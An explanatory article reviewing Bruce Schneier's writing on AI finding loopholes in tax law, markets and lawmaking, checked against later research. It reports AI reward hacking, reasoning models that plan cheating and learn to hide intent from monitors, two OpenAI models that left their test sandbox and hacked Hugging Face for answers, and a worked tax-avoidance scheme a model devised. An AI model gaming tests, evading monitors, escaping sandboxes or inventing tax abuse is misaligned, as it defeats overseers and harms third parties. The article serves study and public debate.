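# Bruce Schneier's Harvard writing on AI, 2019 to 2024: AI hackers, lobbying and democracy

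## What did Schneier write about AI at Harvard, and what does he mean by hacking?

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist and writer who has held posts at Harvard University since 2013. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he argued that AI systems would learn to find and use loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and laws, much as hackers use flaws in software. He also argued that governments fix their rules too slowly to keep up. From 2023, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote many articles on how AI would affect lobbying, lawmaking and elections, which led to their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). Much of this writing depends on an unusually broad definition of hacking.

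Schneier came to the subject from cryptography. His handbook *Applied Cryptography* (1994) explained how encryption algorithms work and how to build them into software, and he helped design several ciphers. More than 250,000 people read his newsletter and blog, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He has been a fellow there since 2013 and a lecturer in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, since 2016, according to the *Bruce Schneier CV*. He is also a faculty affiliate of the science and technology program at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center within the Kennedy School, according to its staff page *Bruce Schneier*. The center's *Announcing the 2021-2022 Cyber Project Non-Resident Fellows* lists him among the "returning" fellows, so he had joined the Cyber Project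 before that academic year.

### The AI writing, 2019 to 2024

He wrote the early pieces mostly for newspapers and magazines. In *Foreign Policy* in June 2019, he disputed the belief that mass surveillance gives China an advantage in AI. In January 2020, he predicted in *The Atlantic* that bots run by foreign actors, domestic groups and the candidates themselves would take over much of political argument online. That same month, he argued in *The New York Times* that bans on facial recognition missed the point, because modern surveillance exists to treat people differently and face-matching is a small part of it. Later that year he co-wrote two pieces for the blogging site Medium on adversarial machine learning, which means feeding a model inputs designed to make it fail. The April piece was about the politics of such attacks and of the defenses against them. In July he and his co-authors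 warned that researchers who test working systems this way may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

The Belfer Center published Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* in April 2021. Schneier wrote in the center's newsletter, in *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, that two Belfer groups published it, the Cybersecurity Project and the Council for the Responsible Use of AI. *WIRED* ran a shorter version within days as *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021). In May he presented the argument at the RSA Conference, a large meeting of the security industry. A computer science conference printed the essay in its proceedings that year as *Invited Talk* (2021).

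In a note to his definition of a hack, Schneier wrote that the essay's material came from a book in progress, due "probably" in 2022. The book, *A Hacker's Mind*, appeared in 2023 with a subtitle about how the powerful bend society's rules. The Belfer Center (2022) had already listed it among that year's books by its faculty and fellows. In a summer 2023 piece for *Harvard Kennedy School Magazine*, Schneier described AI hacking of political and economic systems as one theme of the book. He lists the piece on his website under *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*.

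After ChatGPT launched, he wrote faster, often with Sanders and again mainly for the press. Their essays appeared in *The New York Times* in January 2023, then in *MIT Technology Review*, *Slate*, *The Atlantic* and *Foreign Policy* by June. Belfer published less of this work. His own list, *Essays Tagged "Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center"*, includes a follow-up to the *New York Times* essay, prompted by a letter to the newspaper that an AI had written in reply. It also includes *AI and Trust* (2023), which began as a Kennedy School talk that September. In May 2024, Belfer published an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, and the journal *Communications of the ACM* printed his short article on a security weakness of language models, which is that they take in instructions and data through the same channel.

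### What counts as a hack

Schneier gives "hack" two meanings. The narrower one is a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms "at the expense of some other part of that system." The wider one is anything a system allows that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, which includes harmless surprises. His political argument depends on the narrower meaning, since he worries that the rich and powerful will gain from hacks while everyone else loses.

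For Schneier, hacking differs from cheating because the hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose. Card counting in blackjack, one of his examples, is a hack because the player stays within the rules, unlike a player who hides an ace up his sleeve.

Schneier uses "rules" to mean the rules of the system under attack, so a hack can follow them and still break the law. His main software example is a serious crime. In March 2017 Chinese military hackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a software package, to get into a consumer complaint site run by the credit bureau Equifax. From there they found passwords for other parts of the network, and over four months they took personal information on 147 million people. This is a hack in his sense because Equifax's computers did what their code allowed.

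Schneier says little about how a hack differs from an innovation, but his definition implies most of the difference. A hack works against a system's purpose and leaves someone worse off, while an innovation may serve that purpose or have nothing to do with it. Several of his examples are borderline. He counts Uber and Airbnb as hackers of government regulation, though many of their customers would call them innovators. The first hockey player to curve the blade of his stick made his shots faster and more accurate but the game more dangerous, and no rule covered it because nobody had thought of it. Schneier does not treat hacking as wrong in itself, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *#RSAC* (2021).

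Schneier thinks hacking is inescapable. He points to Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and says he believes the same is true of systems in general. Gödel's theorem is a fair enough analogy, but it lends his belief little support. It covers formal systems rich enough to express arithmetic, and shows that a consistent one leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute, which is different from a tax rule having a use nobody wanted. The long record of people finding such uses is better evidence for his belief.

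### Tax law as code

The tax code is Schneier's main test of whether software terms apply to other systems of rules. He treats it as a set of algorithms that take in a person's finances for the year and produce the amount of tax owed. Like a large program, it is too complex for anyone to check completely. Windows 10 has about 50 million lines of code. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings. In both, much of the complexity lies in how the parts affect one another.

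A bug is a mistake in a law's wording, interpretation or conception, or in how two provisions interact. Schneier's example is a typo in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 that, by his account, put military death benefits in the wrong category of income. Surviving relatives received surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. No taxpayer could use the mistake to pay less, so it was a bug and not a vulnerability.

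A vulnerability is a bug that someone can deliberately exploit. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", an American company assigned its intellectual property rights to foreign subsidiaries, then passed profits through a combination of Irish and Dutch companies to places with little or no tax. The vulnerability came from how several countries' laws interacted, so a reader could study any one of them closely and miss it. Technology companies were well placed to use it because patents are easier to move abroad than factories, and Schneier names Google and Apple. He also gives an estimate that US companies avoid nearly $200 billion a year in US tax, but that figure covers all corporate tax avoidance, not just this arrangement.

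An exploit is a method for using a vulnerability, and in tax it is an avoidance strategy. Schneier compares the tax lawyers and accountants who look for vulnerabilities to "black-hat" researchers, the hackers who look for software flaws to profit from them.

A tax loophole can also be patched quickly, like a flaw in software. The 2017 act capped the deduction for property taxes, but only from 2018, and some homeowners saw that they could pay their 2018 bills before New Year and deduct them in full. On 27 December 2017 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announced that an early payment might be deductible if the local authority had also assessed the tax in 2017. This condition ruled out the trick in most cases.

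Schneier regards that speed as exceptional. It is often unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should make a repair, and in Congress any tax bill means a partisan fight. As evidence, he wrote in April 2021 that lawmakers had still not corrected the mistake about military families, though everyone agreed it was one. But Congress had already reversed the change in December 2019 through the SECURE Act, a retirement savings law. The example still supports him, though less strongly, because an error that nobody defended lasted two years.

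### Speed, scale and scope

Hacking in Schneier's sense doesn't require a computer. He traces the filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill with long speeches, back to ancient Rome. He considers it new that finance, taxation, regulatory compliance and elections now run on computers, which changes how people can hack them.

Schneier begins with speed. High-frequency traders buy and sell as traders always have, but their programs do it faster than any person could, and the designers of the early markets did not plan for that. Scale matters because computers let a system grow much larger than it otherwise would, and a hack of a larger system does more damage. His example is "too big to fail", the position of a company so large that it can take reckless risks and count on the public to rescue it. Scope refers to the presence of computers in almost everything, which means a technique invented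 against one system may work against many others. Schneier added a fourth item, sophistication, in the 2023 magazine piece.

Schneier's examples are of mixed quality. He never says who loses from high-frequency trading, so his account of it fits only the wider meaning of a hack. "Too big to fail" has more to do with governments' fear of a collapse than with computing, which is at most one reason some companies grew so large. His argument is more convincing when he compares the speed of hacking with the speed of fixing the rules. In his summary for the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch*, a seminar on the essay, he writes that people and machines find hacks at computer speed and exploit them at computer scale, while the institutions that must patch the rules work at human speed. Faster hacking would be much less of a problem if legislatures had sped up too.

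### Whose intent?

Schneier admits that the definition is subjective. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "unintended". This is usually easy with software. Nobody who worked on Apache Struts meant it to give strangers access to Equifax's files. But hundreds of legislators vote for a statute for different reasons, and lawyers have long argued over whether a legislature can have a single intention. Schneier says that Congress drafted the 2017 act in haste and in secret, partly by hand, and that it is "pretty much inconceivable" that any member knew precisely what was in it. If he is right, many of its clauses had no shared intention for a taxpayer to subvert.

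One solution is to look at a provision's purpose and ignore what individual members had read. Congress plainly wanted to limit the property tax deduction, and paying a year early defeats that purpose. This approach works less well when the aim is less obvious, as with the Double Irish, which Schneier calls "definitely" unintended in three countries. A government that keeps taxes low to attract foreign companies may be content with the result. A legislature that knows about a loophole and leaves it open for decades has also arguably adopted it.

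Law also differs from software in who decides what the rules allow. A computer either runs an instruction or rejects it, but a taxpayer acts on a reading of the law that an official or a judge may later reject, as happened to most of the homeowners who paid early. Under the IRS's reading, they had not followed the rules, so their early payments were a failed hack, if they were a hack at all.

Schneier's own view of this flexibility is unsettled. In 2021 he wrote that complicated sets of rules are especially easy to hack, and then that systems built on loose social norms are more vulnerable than rigid ones because they leave more room for interpretation. But room for interpretation also allowed the IRS to act within days. By 2024, in the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, he and Raghavan were blaming rigid systems, which cannot cope with a messy world and whose rules "will always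 have loopholes".

Loopholes that lobbyists write are harder to classify. Schneier lists several provisions of the 2017 act that he regards as deliberate vulnerabilities, among them a tax break for oil and gas investment partnerships and an exemption that spares all but about one estate in a thousand from estate tax. The sponsor of such an amendment does not always know what it does. He compares the practice to a programmer hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in a product. He says the lobbyist has hacked the legislative process and the programmer the software development process, but neither has hacked the code itself.

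That answer is consistent with his definition. An oil partnership that claims its tax break is using the clause as its author intended, so it isn't using the tax code in an unintended way. But the answer shifts the question from what the tax code is meant to do to what lawmaking is for. If lawmaking is meant to let members of Congress weigh what they enact, then a clause that a lobbyist slips past them, perhaps even past its sponsor, subverts that purpose. The estate tax exemption is a weaker case because the parties have fought publicly for years over who should pay that tax, and people who dislike the outcome may simply have lost the vote. To tell a hack from a lost vote, an investigator would need to know which members understood a clause before they passed it, and the text of a statute doesn't show that.

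## How could an AI find loopholes in taxes, laws and markets, and has one done so?

In 2021 Schneier described two ways an AI could end up hacking a tax code or a market. Someone might give it the rules and tell it to look for profitable loopholes, or it might find one without being asked while pursuing another goal. Both have since happened in some form. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers asked a language model for tax strategies, and it produced one that appears to be new. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test. There is much stronger evidence that AI can hack software than that it can find loopholes in law, largely because it is easy to check whether a software hack works.

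### Hacks nobody asked for

Schneier thought an AI that finds loopholes without being asked is more dangerous than one told to look for them, "because we might never know it happened." It starts with reward hacking, in which an AI reaches its stated goal in a way its designers neither wanted nor intended. In 2018 a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture trained an AI by rewarding it for not hitting the bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backwards, because there were no sensors on the back. In a block-stacking task, researchers measured height by the position of one block's bottom face, and the AI turned that block upside down instead of stacking it.

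Schneier accepts that poorly chosen goals cause such failures, but he doubts that anyone can specify a goal completely. People leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to rule out buying a plantation or snatching a cup from a stranger, because the friend understands the context and means well. Schneier argues that an AI would not fully understand the context, and that designers who ruled out one unwanted action would miss others.

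Schneier illustrated the risk with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and run the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The engineers knew they were cheating, but he argued that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might come up with the same trick without realizing it was cheating.

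The explainability problem could hide such a loophole, since even programmers with full access to an AI system's code often cannot learn how it reached an answer. Schneier's example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers trained on the medical data of about 700,000 people. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find nearly impossible to predict, but the researchers did not know how it did this. Schneier also suspected that forcing an AI to explain its decisions might make them worse.

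Scientists at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen without reading its code, by testing the cars on the road and measuring their emissions. A tax authority that sees a company's tax bill collapse while its business stays the same also has a reason to investigate, even if it can't tell how an AI came up with the plan. Schneier was more worried about hacks with subtle effects, where the explainability problem matters more.

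### What an AI would need

Schneier set three conditions for an AI to invent a hack: someone must formalize the system's rules so that a computer can process them, the AI must have a goal, and it must get feedback on how well it is doing. The board game Go meets all three. Most of the reward hacking known in 2021 came from games and simulations because they meet these conditions too. When Schneier posted the *WIRED* version on his blog, as *When AIs Start Hacking*, a game developer replied that AIs had won tournaments of the space game *Traveller* in 1981 and 1982 by finding holes in its rules. The developer also called it "sleight-of-hand" to generalize from games to the real world.

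Schneier's conditions were partly an answer to that objection. He expected finance to come first because its rules are designed for computers to handle, and he imagined giving an AI the world's financial data, laws and news with the goal of "maximum profit legally." Profit is also an unusually clear measure of success. Tax law would be harder because, although much of it consists of formulas, some of it is ambiguous, and he thought that ambiguity would be difficult to translate into code. Sports and lawmaking would be harder still because an AI would have to model how people behave. He therefore expected ambiguity to protect most human institutions for a while.

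Schneier made several forecasts, some of which he labeled as guesses. He expected AI to routinely beat human teams at hacking contests in less than a decade, though entirely autonomous cyberattacks were still "years" away. People would probably learn within a decade how many unknown tax loopholes an AI could find. New hacks of the legislative process would take "a long time", and practical uses of general AI were probably decades off.

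### Hacking contests and real software

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into computer systems and sometimes also defend their own. The US military's research agency, DARPA, held one for machines only in 2016. The winner, a system called Mayhem, then entered that year's human contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and came last.

AI had improved a great deal by 2025, but unevenly. Anthropic entered its model Claude in that year's DEF CON qualifier, where it solved nothing. In a June contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th of about 180. A November contest gave human-only and AI-assisted teams the same challenges. A human-only team solved all 36 and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved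 the best AI team*, but the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster.

In 2026 an AI system finished first among 688 teams at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, though 15 other teams had the same score (Shapira, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, 2026). In April, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI working alone still could not solve most challenges at the hardest events, such as DEF CON. In a defense contest against ten teams of eight college students, a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents came seventh, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

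These results fall short of AI routinely beating the best human teams, but Schneier's forecast runs until 2031, and newer models are much stronger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step." The autonomous attacks that Schneier had said were "years" away therefore took about five years. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model still could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

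Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organizations, records of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering selected companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so some of the rise may reflect spending. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

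Software suits Schneier's conditions because an exploit either works or fails. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models partly because it could write an exploit to check that a suspected flaw was real.

The best support for "finance first" in Epoch AI's review is a test built from 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability Anthropic tested it on. A smart contract's financial rules are code, and the test scores a model by how much money it takes. But criminals or researchers had already exploited all of these contracts between 2020 and 2025, and breaking one is closer to ordinary software hacking than to finding a gap in banking law.

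### Asking a model for a tax shelter

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tried something close to Schneier's thought experiment about the tax code. They collected 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public registry of suspect transactions. The others came from court decisions, an IRS news release and two widely publicized flaws in the 2017 tax act. Public accounts leave out the working details, so a tax specialist needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each strategy.

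In one strategy, a foreigner owns an asset with a market value of $20 and a "basis" of $100. Basis, usually the purchase price, is the figure used to measure a gain or loss for tax, so selling the asset at $20 would produce an $80 loss. The strategy aims to give that loss to an American taxpayer while the foreigner keeps property rights worth $20. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, which keeps the $100 basis. After further steps, the American receives the sole power to take the property of a smaller trust within it. US law generally treats whoever holds such a power as the owner for tax purposes, so the American can claim an $80 loss on an asset that fell in value while someone else owned it. At a tax rate of 25%, the $80 deduction saves $20, as much as the asset is worth.

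The researchers then broke each strategy by changing one step. In this example, they gave the foreigner the power over the smaller trust, which leaves the American with no loss to claim. They asked three reasoning models whether each broken strategy was still "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid penalties. No expert would have called any of them viable. OpenAI's o3 rated 12 of the 36 viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 rated 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 rated 20. Llama 3.3, an older model without reasoning training, rated 31 viable.

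The three reasoning models did better on the stricter question of whether the strategy was legally correct, rejecting all 36. That score means little, because the researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until the models rejected every one. The rewriting also removed unresolved details that the models had used to find ways to make broken strategies work, so they would probably have wrongly judged more of the original versions viable too.

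The models were worse at writing strategies than at judging them. When the researchers blanked out one step of a known strategy, the best models supplied an equivalent step only slightly more than half the time. The researchers also asked two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5, to write whole strategies from only the background facts, the goals and the relevant law. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant a plan that worked legally and made basic commercial sense. o1-preview scored a 3 on 11 of its 36 strategies and averaged 1.47. Claude 3.5 scored seven 3s and averaged 1.23.

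One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which pools several parties' money, with a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, which passes a $90 loss to the taxpayer. The other parties then put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet and passes only $10 of the gain to the taxpayer. The taxpayer reports a net loss of $80, although the fund broke even on the straddle. Closing both bets within one year avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on straddles. The other parties receive most of the gain, so the plan would work best if they paid little tax.

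The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier version. This is evidence for Schneier's claim that an AI could invent a tax loophole, though it rests on an expert's grade rather than a court ruling. The model's prompt also contained the facts, goals and legal provisions behind a known strategy, so people had already chosen where to look. The experiment did not test whether an AI could search the whole tax code and return dozens or thousands of loopholes, as Schneier had imagined.

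### Does law still have to become code?

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), a French team, took the approach that Schneier's first condition implies. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, they translated selected company and tax laws by hand into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Their model had a US parent company with a technology patent, markets in four countries and Bermuda as a tax haven. A search program then tried many ways of creating subsidiaries and of transferring or licensing the patent.

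Every complete plan earned the same revenue before tax, so the profits after tax should have been nearly equal. Instead they fell into distinct groups, which suggested loopholes. Plans in the most profitable group used certain Dutch tax provisions almost three times each on average, while plans in the other groups used them less than once. A second program looked for the structure that the profitable plans shared and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which then licensed it to others. This is the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which the researchers had chosen as their test case, so the system rediscovered a known loophole from laws that people had picked for it.

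The two studies have opposite weaknesses. The French system can calculate what each plan earns under its rules, but someone must first write those rules as code, and the team found that even larger language models were too unreliable at translating law into code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues avoided this step by having their models read statutes and court decisions directly. So Schneier was wrong that an AI could not start without formal rules. Ambiguity also protected tax law less than he expected, because a taxpayer can profit from a plan that is only arguably legal and hope to avoid an audit.

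His third condition has held up better. No program can test whether a court would accept a tax strategy, and the models were poor substitutes for an expert. When the reasoning models graded a sample of the generated strategies, their rankings agreed only loosely with the specialist's, with correlations of 0.30 for Claude 4 and 0.48 for the other two, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Even so, a tax agency could end up with a long list of plausible loopholes and too few experts to sort it.

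Schneier misjudged formalization and made his weakest forecast because he set general AI aside and wrote about systems built for one task, such as driving a car. But o1-preview was not built for tax planning, and general-purpose models now write exploits as well. Whether they count as general AI in his sense, which includes acting in a "very general and human way", depends on how strictly one reads his definition. Either way, practical uses of broadly capable AI did not take decades to arrive. He gave no year for his forecast about legislatures, and within two years he and Sanders were writing about how AI might help lobbyists find weak points in lawmaking.

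### Does an AI know that it is cheating?

Schneier wrote that an AI "doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating" and has no conception of the limits it is going beyond. That claim has become harder to defend since the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that an OpenAI model often wrote in these steps that it planned to cheat on a programming task. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 would cheat on a task and then, when asked, acknowledge that this was not what the user wanted.

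These findings weaken the idea that reward hacking comes from ignorance, and so the hope that teaching an AI more context would stop it, though they don't show whether a model understands cheating as a person does. They also make the explainability problem less severe, because investigators can sometimes read the model's plan. They may not always be able to do so. When Baker and colleagues trained a model to avoid thoughts about cheating, it kept cheating and learned to hide its intent.

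The most serious known case came in July 2026. OpenAI was running two models through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks inside an isolated environment, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models left that environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). This was reward hacking, as with the vacuum, but the victim was another company. Schneier had feared that nobody would be able to see such a hack. OpenAI did have several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, but it missed or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

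### Would the defense win?

Schneier was optimistic about the long run. A software company could use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities before releasing a product, leaving attackers little to find. Older software would remain exposed, so the transition would be dangerous. He argued that a legislator, a watchdog group or a journalist could likewise run a bill through an AI and publish its loopholes before the vote.

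There is good evidence that AI can find flaws in software. In a DARPA contest for automated defense that ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the number planted as 70, while Shapira cites a later count of 63. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average. Epoch AI warned that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster than they do now to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

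An AI could draft an amendment to a tax law just as quickly, but a legislature still has to pass it, and Congress was slow to fix even the undisputed error about military families. Many loopholes have defenders, and one reader of Schneier's blog objected that such flaws were "Bought and paid for by people who do not want them fixed." Schneier had conceded part of this in the essay, writing that finding a vulnerability "doesn't mean that vulnerabilities will get fixed" and that some legislative hacks may become too entrenched to patch. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* notes in its account of his later book that governments sometimes accept a hack and make it part of the rules. His prediction that "defense will prevail in the end" therefore depends on legislatures' willingness to close the gaps, which better AI cannot supply.

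Publicizing loopholes can also help people exploit them. Fratrič and colleagues want every new law tested publicly, with the results in an open database. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who would use AI to help taxpayers avoid tax. Publishing loopholes in a bill carries little risk because nobody can use them before it passes, but tax avoiders can use published loopholes in an existing law until the legislature acts.

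Testing bills before a vote would help most with mistakes that no one wants. It could also help with deliberate loopholes, because legislators who had seen a published warning could no longer plausibly claim that a lobbyist had added the clause without their noticing. But the warnings would have to be reliable, and legislators could easily dismiss those from a model that judges 20 of 36 broken tax strategies viable.

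## How did Sanders and Schneier expect AI to influence lawmaking?

Sanders and Schneier expected AI to make lobbying cheaper and better targeted, with most of the benefit going to people who already had money and access. Schneier first wrote in 2021 about machines that pose as ordinary citizens. He and Sanders later wrote about software that would work out which legislator to approach, and about amendments so small that nobody would notice them. There is now good evidence that officials mistake machine-written letters for real ones, but it is much harder to show that such letters have changed a law.

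### Persona bots and fake comments

In the part of the 2021 essay about AI hacking people, Schneier described persona bots, AIs that pose as ordinary people online and occasionally post political messages. A persona bot might chat about plants in a gardening group, then one day share an article about a health worker's allergic reaction to a vaccine, with a worried comment. One bot would change little, but he asked what thousands or millions would do. He wrote that bots posted about a fifth of all political tweets during the 2016 US election, and that these were mostly simple programs repeating slogans.

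Schneier predicted that persona bots would "break" notice and comment, the process in which US agencies publish a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments on it. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The commission received about 22 million comments, perhaps half of them under stolen identities. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that a campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million comments, while a single college student who supported it sent 7 million with a script. Only 6% of all the comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot.

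A language model can word every comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard undergraduate used a text generator to submit 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal, and Medicaid's administrators accepted them as the views of real people. The administrators were then told which comments these were, and the comments were withdrawn, so the test could not show whether they would have affected the decision.

US law gives agencies some protection against mass comments. As Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument counts, so ten thousand rewordings of one complaint should carry no more legal weight than one. But someone has to read the comments to discover that they repeat each other, and reporters do cite the totals.

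People could fake comment totals without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the federal comment site, could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tried this on one proposal and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

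### A legislature as data

Schneier predicted that AI would be slow to hack lawmaking but did not say how it could model a legislature. In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) asked how to turn a real system, such as a legislature, into numerical data that a machine-learning model can use, a process called featurization. They later revised the paper to cover ChatGPT.

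One option is a graph, in which each person or institution is a point and each relationship is a line between two points. An invented example has one lobbyist and a committee of five legislators. Adams and Baker support a bill, Cole and Diaz oppose it, and Evans hasn't stated a position. An engineer records two numbers for every pair of people, such as how many bills they have sponsored together and how often they meet, which gives a table of 6 × 6 × 2, or 72, entries. Three facts about each person, such as party, seniority and years on the committee, add another 18.

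In the paper's notation, the first table, *A*, has dimensions *n* × *n* × *p*, for *n* actors and *p* facts about each relationship. The second, *X*, has dimensions *n* × *m*, for *m* facts about each actor. Another table, *Y*, holds the known results of past cases, from which the model learns how the facts in *A* and *X* are associated with outcomes.

The model predicts Evans's unstated position from the people around Evans. If Evans usually votes with Baker, it might put the chance of a yes at 70%. It uses the whole graph to predict the outcome. If the other four votes are certain and Evans's vote decides the result, the bill also has a 70% chance of passing. A lobbyist who wants to defeat the bill could add a line between herself and Evans and run the model again. If the chance fell to 55%, she would have a good reason to ask Evans for a meeting.

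A hidden link is an undisclosed relationship. Suppose Cole refuses to see the lobbyist, but Cole and Diaz keep proposing nearly identical amendments even though they come from different parties and have little in common. The model would infer that they are in contact, and the lobbyist could try to reach Cole through Diaz. Sanders and Schneier add that someone could use an improper link for blackmail.

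The other option is a sequence, a dated list of actions such as a phone call, a hearing or an amendment. A sequence model estimates the final outcome after each action and can also predict the next action. The lobbyist could use it to compare how likely the bill's sponsor is to withdraw it after a call before the first hearing and after a call following the hearing.

Sanders and Schneier knew of no dataset made for these tasks. A graph model typically needs hundreds of actors to predict positions, thousands of relationships to predict links and thousands of whole graphs to predict outcomes, but the invented committee is a single graph. They expected engineers to overcome this shortage by mining public records, and by training a model on one state or subject and adapting it to another. They thought it more likely that, in the near term, human lobbyists or attackers would use AI for narrow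 tasks, such as searching leaked messages. They also said politics may be too hard to hack reliably, since intelligent people have tried and failed for generations.

Public records are a weaker basis than this suggests, because a lobbyist most wants to know about private conversations. The records show who voted with whom and who sat on which committee, but a map drawn from shared committee seats would miss many of those conversations.

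Sanders and Schneier also asked whether they should publish such a paper. They defended it as responsible disclosure, the security practice of reporting a flaw to whoever controls the system, which in a democracy is the public. The comparison is loose because a software company can often patch a flaw before attackers hear of it, whereas a report to the public also reaches attackers. They also worried that an AI that could steer legislation could block the laws meant to restrain it, which might leave AI hacking "fundamentally ungovernable".

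### Choosing whom to lobby

Sanders and Schneier took the argument to *The New York Times* in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* warned of AI that combines easily produced text with the ability to choose whom to lobby. Even large numbers of comments and posts have limited effect on their own, and knowing which legislators to target is no use without something to send them. An AI system that could do both could look for a member of Congress who has influence with party leaders but so low a public profile that few lobbyists compete for her attention. It could then find the interest group that most affects her positions, and perhaps estimate how large a donation would move that group.

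Human lobbyists already do all this, but it takes decades of experience, so the expertise is scarce and expensive. Most firms work in one state because laws and procedures vary so much. In the essay, Sanders and Schneier imagine a firm that uses AI to try to place text in every bill in Congress, or in every state legislature at once.

Cheap expertise could also help people who have never been able to afford a lobbyist, which Sanders and Schneier called the biggest possible benefit. They still expected the most powerful institutions to gain most, because lobbying would still require money and people to meet legislators in person, and both would matter more if good strategy became cheap. This reasoning is plausible, but they offered no data for it. A tenants' group without a strategist may gain more from its first one than a corporation gains from a slightly better one.

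### The AI-written reply

A few days later the newspaper printed a letter, written by ChatGPT, that argued against regulating the technology. In their revised paper, Sanders and Schneier called this a case of AI "essentially defending itself". This is odd, since ChatGPT writes only in response to prompts. Their reply to the letter, *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI*, which the Belfer Center published on February 9, 2023, is more careful. It describes such systems as tools that people direct and identifies "malicious human actors" as the threat.

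The Belfer essay rejects several obvious responses. Regulating AI is essential but too slow to be enough. Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable and would also flag people who use AI to translate or to put their own opinions into words. Identity checks and longer procedures would not weaken those who are already powerful. Withholding public records to deprive the models of data would sacrifice transparency that citizens need.

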